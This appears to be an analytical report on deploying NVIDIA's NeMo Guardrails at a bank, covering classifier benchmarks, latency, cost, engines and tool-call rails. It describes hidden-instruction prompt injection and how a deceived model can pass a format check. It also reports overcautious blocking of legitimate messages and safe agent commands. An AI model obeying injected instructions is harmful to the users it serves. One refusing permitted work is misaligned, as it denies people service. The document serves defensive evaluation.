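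NVIDIA has since trained its own safety models. For one, it used a dataset with more than 35,000 human-annotated samples. A later model covers 23 categories of harm and nine languages. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes an in-house test on 215 interactions with a company chatbot. With only its instructions and documents, the system detected 75% of policy violations. Adding a content-safety model raised this to 83%, jailbreak detection to 89%, and topic control to 99%.

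Topic control, which keeps the chatbot on its subject, accounted for the largest part of the improvement. NVIDIA did not report how often the system refused acceptable requests. Without that figure, a bank cannot work out how many customers it would turn away for each violation it caught.

### Models that reason or examine images

A bank may want to block requests that are harmless elsewhere, such as those for investment advice. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* introduced a model for this purpose in November 2025. The developer supplies a written policy, and the model applies it immediately or after a sentence of reasoning. Makesh Sreedhar, Traian Rebedea and Christopher Parisien, three of Dinu's co-authors on the 2023 paper, did the research behind it. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), they found that safety models trained to reason could get competitive results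 with much less training data, and that short reasoning did not have to reduce performance.

NVIDIA measured the model with F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and have a maximum of 1. Reasoning raised the average on two test sets of custom policies, DynaGuardrail and CoSA, from 0.857 to 0.868, but lowered the average on general safety tests from 0.848 to 0.842. The improvement over older methods was much larger. The model scored 0.76 on ToxicChat with or without reasoning, compared with 0.53 for Llama Guard and 0.27 for the moderation prompt in 2024, though the scores may not come from exactly the same messages.

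NVIDIA has deprecated its hosted version of that model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) presents a newer one that supports custom policies and can also examine images. In NVIDIA's tests on DynaGuardrail, reasoning raised the score for finance from 0.84 to 0.85 and for tax from 0.86 to 0.89, but lowered it for safety from 0.91 to 0.86. A bank therefore has reason to test its own policy with and without reasoning before paying for the extra reasoning.

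The model labelled 89% of prompts correctly on VLGuard, a test set that pairs text with images, but only 55% on MM-SafetyBench, another such set. Its F1 score on MM-SafetyBench was 0.71, which is what 55% accuracy would produce if every prompt were harmful. In that case, the model missed 45% of the harmful prompts.

NVIDIA also estimated the model's false alarm rate using three collections of images and questions that it assumed were entirely harmless. The model flagged 0.1% of the items in AI2D, which contains science diagrams, 3% of those in MMMU, which contains exam questions, and 6% of those in DocVQA, which contains scanned documents. The DocVQA figure is the most relevant to a bank whose customers send photographs of letters and statements.

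## Deciding whether to deploy the toolkit

Rails make an application slower and more expensive to run. Rebedea and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a reply produced through the three-stage dialogue took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain call to the model. The runtime must run the stages in sequence because it uses the canonical form to generate the next step. The prompts are also longer than usual because they include examples.

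Customers with ordinary questions wait longest, because their messages go through all three stages, while a refused political question needs only one call.

The table below uses invented timings of 1 second for each full call to the model and 0.3 seconds for each safety check. In this example, the bank runs two checks on the customer's message and one on the reply.

| Setup | Seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|
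| Model alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Three-stage dialogue | 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Dialogue and checks, one after another | 0.6 + 3.0 + 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Dialogue, with the two input checks in parallel | 0.3 + 3.0 + 0.3 | 3.6 |
| No dialogue rules, input checks in parallel | 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.3 | 1.6 |
| No dialogue rules, input checks while the model writes | 1.0 + 0.3 | 1.3 |

Most of the delay comes from the dialogue stages, so a bank that needs only safety checks can avoid most of it. Running checks in parallel doesn't reduce the bill, because the bank still pays for every call.

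In a March 2026 test, *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, the blogger zihaoliu sent 500 prompts to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the toolkit's input and output checks switched on but no dialogue rules. The median reply took 443 milliseconds longer than without the checks, a 6.8% increase that was not statistically significant. Harmless messages took about 600 to 960 milliseconds longer. Each message needed three calls here too, but two were checks, which probably finished quickly because they produce very little text. Token use rose by 65%, from 656 to 1,084 per request. The test sent one request at a time, 40 seconds apart, so delays could be longer on a busy service, which would also reach its provider's rate limits sooner.

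### Ways to reduce the delay

Dinu and his co-authors expected complaints about cost. They argued that developers should have the choice, since some would pay extra for a safer assistant. They also argued that computing would get cheaper and that small models could take over some steps.

The first beta release added two shortcuts for dialogue rules, according to the release note *NVIDIA/NeMo-Guardrails v0.6.0*. In `single_call` mode, the model produces the canonical form, the next step and the reply together. In `embeddings_only` mode, the runtime picks the canonical form by searching for similar sample messages, without calling the model. This is fast, but the bank's rule then depends entirely on the search that Dong and colleagues criticised.

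Version 0.18.0, from November 2025, can store the verdicts of safety models and reuse them, according to NVIDIA's release notes. This helps when many customers send the same text, for example by clicking a suggested question.

The assistant can also display its reply while the model is still writing it, with the output checks examining the text in chunks. A bank should look at the `stream_first` setting before using this feature. When the setting is on, customers can see a chunk, including any card number in it, before the check on it has finished.

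The largest change is IORails, a second engine that NVIDIA introduced in March 2026. It runs input and output checks by calling their code directly instead of running a Colang flow for each one. In May 2026, NVIDIA added speculative generation, which runs the input checks while the model writes its reply. If a check blocks the message, the engine discards the reply before the customer sees it, but the bank still pays for it. GitPedia's copy of the release notes describes this as hiding the delay of input checks "while still guaranteeing response safety", which is true only to the extent that the checks are right.

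According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, speculative generation does not work with streaming, so a bank has to choose between them. Speculative generation also switches off if an input check rewrites the message, for example by masking a phone number, because the model would otherwise read the original. Any check that rewrites text also forces all the others to run one after another.

### Whether IORails supports Colang dialogue rules

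IORails reads configuration files in the Colang 1.0 format, but it cannot run dialogue flows, checks on retrieved documents or a developer's own Python actions. Those still need LLMRails, the original engine.

NVIDIA recommends that developers have the toolkit select the engine automatically. It uses IORails when the configuration allows and otherwise falls back to LLMRails, which is slower, and logs the reason. Adding one rule about politics can therefore move the whole assistant to LLMRails without anyone noticing. Setting `require_iorails=True` prevents this by making the program fail at startup.

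The bank's configuration would fall back because of its politics flow and its custom check for card numbers. The bank could replace the flow with NVIDIA's topic-control model and the custom check with the toolkit's built-in pattern matching, both of which run on IORails. The fact-checking rail and the hallucination check are harder to move because, according to NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*, they read parts of the conversation's state that IORails does not supply. About 78% of the built-in checks run on IORails, counting input and output versions separately.

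Colang matters less than it did in 2023, when even the safety checks were actions called from Colang flows. Developers can now check messages, replies and tool calls without writing any Colang, and NVIDIA's main development work in 2026 has gone into the engine that doesn't use it. But NVIDIA still names dialogue modelling as the toolkit's distinguishing feature, and says it knows of no other guardrails toolkit that offers it.

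This also weakens a common criticism, that developers must learn a new language. The post by zihaoliu lists learning Colang among the work the toolkit requires, along with configuring an embedding model and writing prompts for the checks. Dinu and his co-authors had already written that anyone who knows Python should feel confident with Colang after a few examples. A bank that only wants safety checks no longer has to learn it. Colang is still worth learning if the assistant must follow a fixed procedure, such as confirming a customer's identity before discussing an account.

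### Comparison with simpler protection

The same blog post compared NeMo Guardrails with a carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions a developer sends with every conversation) and with Guardrails AI, an open-source library that validates a model's output. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the responses.

| Setup | Direct harmful requests that succeeded | Hidden instructions that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
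|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1.8% | 28.9% | 0% |
| Guardrails AI | 0% | 31.0% | 2.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |

The system prompt stopped 108 of the 110 direct requests, so the two libraries could stop at most two more. For an assistant that only talks to customers, this is a good argument for starting with a system prompt and adding rails when tests reveal a problem.

Hidden instructions are commands that an attacker places in an email or document for the model to read. NeMo Guardrails cut successful attacks of this kind by almost two thirds. The post lists 250 such attacks, but half of the 500 prompts were harmless and 110 were direct requests, which leaves only about 140. The drop is still too large to be chance. The post's explanation, that each message was compared with known safe conversations, is less convincing because an LLM also judged every message and reply,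 and the test did not separate the effects of the two. A bank that copied only the comparison might not get the same protection.

The absence of false refusals is encouraging, but the check prompts explicitly allowed educational questions and words with two meanings, and the harmless test set consisted of questions such as how to kill a zombie process in Linux. Zero refusals in 241 prompts is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, or roughly 120 refusals among the 9,900 harmless messages in the earlier example.

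Guardrails AI did badly on hidden instructions because the test used it to enforce a format. The model had to state whether its answer was safe, and the library checked that the statement was there, but a deceived model can still include the statement in the correct format. The library is better suited to making sure that, say, a loan application reaches the bank's database with every field in the right format.

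A single classifier such as Llama Guard suits a developer who wants to screen for general harm and has no rules of their own about topics or procedures. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, compared many such classifiers on 7,232 prompts. It found no overall best one, since some catch more harmful prompts and others refuse fewer harmless ones, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse for the business. The benchmark tested how well classifiers check prompts, not replies, and did not test NeMo Guardrails as a whole.

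These options can be used together. NeMo Guardrails includes ready-made rails for Guardrails AI and Llama Guard, and the main model can keep its system prompt. Determined users can still sometimes get past any of them, so Dinu and his co-authors advised against relying on the toolkit alone.

### False refusals from sample configurations

Developers who copy an example into a live service are likely to block many legitimate customers. The quickstart in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* checks messages for personal data and for words associated with secrets. It blocks "My name is John Smith" and any message containing the word "password", so customers of a bank that used it could not report a forgotten password.

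The quickstart is meant to show that the checks respond, and it does. NVIDIA cautions that the built-in rails "may or may not be suitable for a given production use case" and leaves developers to find out. That is reasonable for a general toolkit, but it means the bank should budget for tuning as well as installation. In this case, the bank could mask the name instead of refusing the message, but it would lose speculative generation.

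### Rails for agents that use tools

If the bank lets its assistant make transfers, a bad decision by the assistant can lose a customer's money. Checks on the conversation are not enough, because the harm may come from a tool call that the customer never sees.

The toolkit has had rails for tool calls since October 2025. A developer can now attach checks to each tool. Some are fixed rules that examine the arguments of a call, so the bank could block every transfer above £500 regardless of the conversation. Another uses an LLM to judge whether the call is safe. Matching checks examine what a tool returns, which is where hidden instructions in an email or web page would enter. NVIDIA warns in its guide to tools that tool results bypass validation if a developer uses only input rails.

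These per-tool checks run only on IORails. A configuration that combines them with a dialogue flow will not start, so the bank cannot put its transfer limit and its Colang rule about politics in one configuration. It would have to use the topic-control model for politics or run two configurations.

Checks designed for conversation can fail badly on an agent's commands. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper that presents a competing tool, used NeMo Guardrails as a baseline and found that it blocked 96.2% of safe actions, including routine ones such as `git status`, which lists changed files. A list of 50 handwritten patterns blocked no safe actions but missed 88.4% of the actions it should have blocked. The competing tool wrongly blocked 2.3% and missed 5.4%.

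A rival's baseline deserves some suspicion, and this one used NeMo Guardrails as a dialogue framework. If its prompt was like NVIDIA's sample, which forbids messages containing code, it would block most commands. The result is a good reason not to reuse chat checks for tool calls, but it does not show how well the newer per-tool checks work.

Where the check runs also matters. Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, protects a banking agent without changing its code by placing the toolkit in a proxy that inspects the agent's requests. Red Hat warns in its documentation that the toolkit's chat service may change or drop parts of a request. For tool calling, it suggests calling the model and the checks separately. It also describes connecting the toolkit to a gateway through which all of a company's agents reach their tools. An agent misled by a hidden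 instruction would still have to pass the gateway's checks. The bank should also set a transfer limit in its payment system, which would hold even if someone configured the rails wrongly.

### Adoption and readiness for production

By December 3, 2026, pepy.tech had counted 5.3 million downloads of the *nemoguardrails* package, including 479,164 in the previous 30 days, nearly four times the monthly average since the launch. But the count includes downloads by automated systems that reinstall the package every time they test a program, so it doesn't show how many companies use the toolkit. NVIDIA may soon have better data, because the toolkit has sent it anonymous usage reports since May 2026. The reports contain no prompts or replies, and a bank can turn them off.

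Red Hat's support is stronger evidence. The company includes the toolkit in OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI models, and customers do not need an NVIDIA subscription. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) calls it "enterprise-ready", and *Deploy NeMo Guardrails on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Geada, 2026) explains how to install it on a company's servers. But Red Hat helps develop the toolkit, so this is a partner's opinion. As recently as June, Red Hat (2026) listed it as a Technology Preview, a label for features outside the company's normal production support, while an older guardrail system was generally available. A bank should check the current status before signing a contract.

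Other companies have connected their products to NeMo Guardrails. NVIDIA names ActiveFence and Hive, which detect harmful or AI-generated content, and the monitoring companies Fiddler and Weights & Biases. These integrations are a sign of commercial interest, but not evidence that customers rely on the toolkit.

NVIDIA's README for version 0.17.0, from October 2025, still advised against production use. By May 2026, NVIDIA had removed that warning and left only the milder caution about the built-in rails. It still describes the open-source library as being for building and testing guardrails, while it calls a separate packaged service based on the same configuration "production-ready".

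According to NVIDIA's release notes, until version 0.24.0 the toolkit could treat an unreadable answer from a content-safety model as a pass. Version 0.24.0 also removed the automatic conversion of `True` and `False` into decisions to allow or block. The bank's card-number flow should still work, because it tests the result itself, but actions that relied on the conversion need rewriting. Version 0.24.1 then fixed how the toolkit reads answers from NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3.5 safety model. A team that can test every upgrade can use the toolkit in production, but it is a poor choice for a company that wants to install it once and leave it alone.

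### What to measure before launch

NVIDIA suggests calculating a policy compliance rate, the share of test interactions in which the assistant behaves as the rules require. The bank should also record missed violations and false refusals separately. It can start with public test sets, as Geada (2026), in *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub*, does, but it also needs its own customers' messages. Before launch it should measure:

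- **False refusals.** If the checks refuse none of 3,000 real, harmless messages, the true rate is probably below 0.1%.
- **Violations that get through**, with the rails on and off. The tests should include instructions hidden in documents if the assistant reads any.
- **Delay at peak load**, for the slowest replies as well as the median.
- **Cost per conversation**, including the checks and any replies that the engine discards.
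- **Behaviour when a check fails**, for instance because the safety model times out or returns an unreadable answer.
- **Wrong decisions on tool calls**, counted separately for each tool that can change an account.
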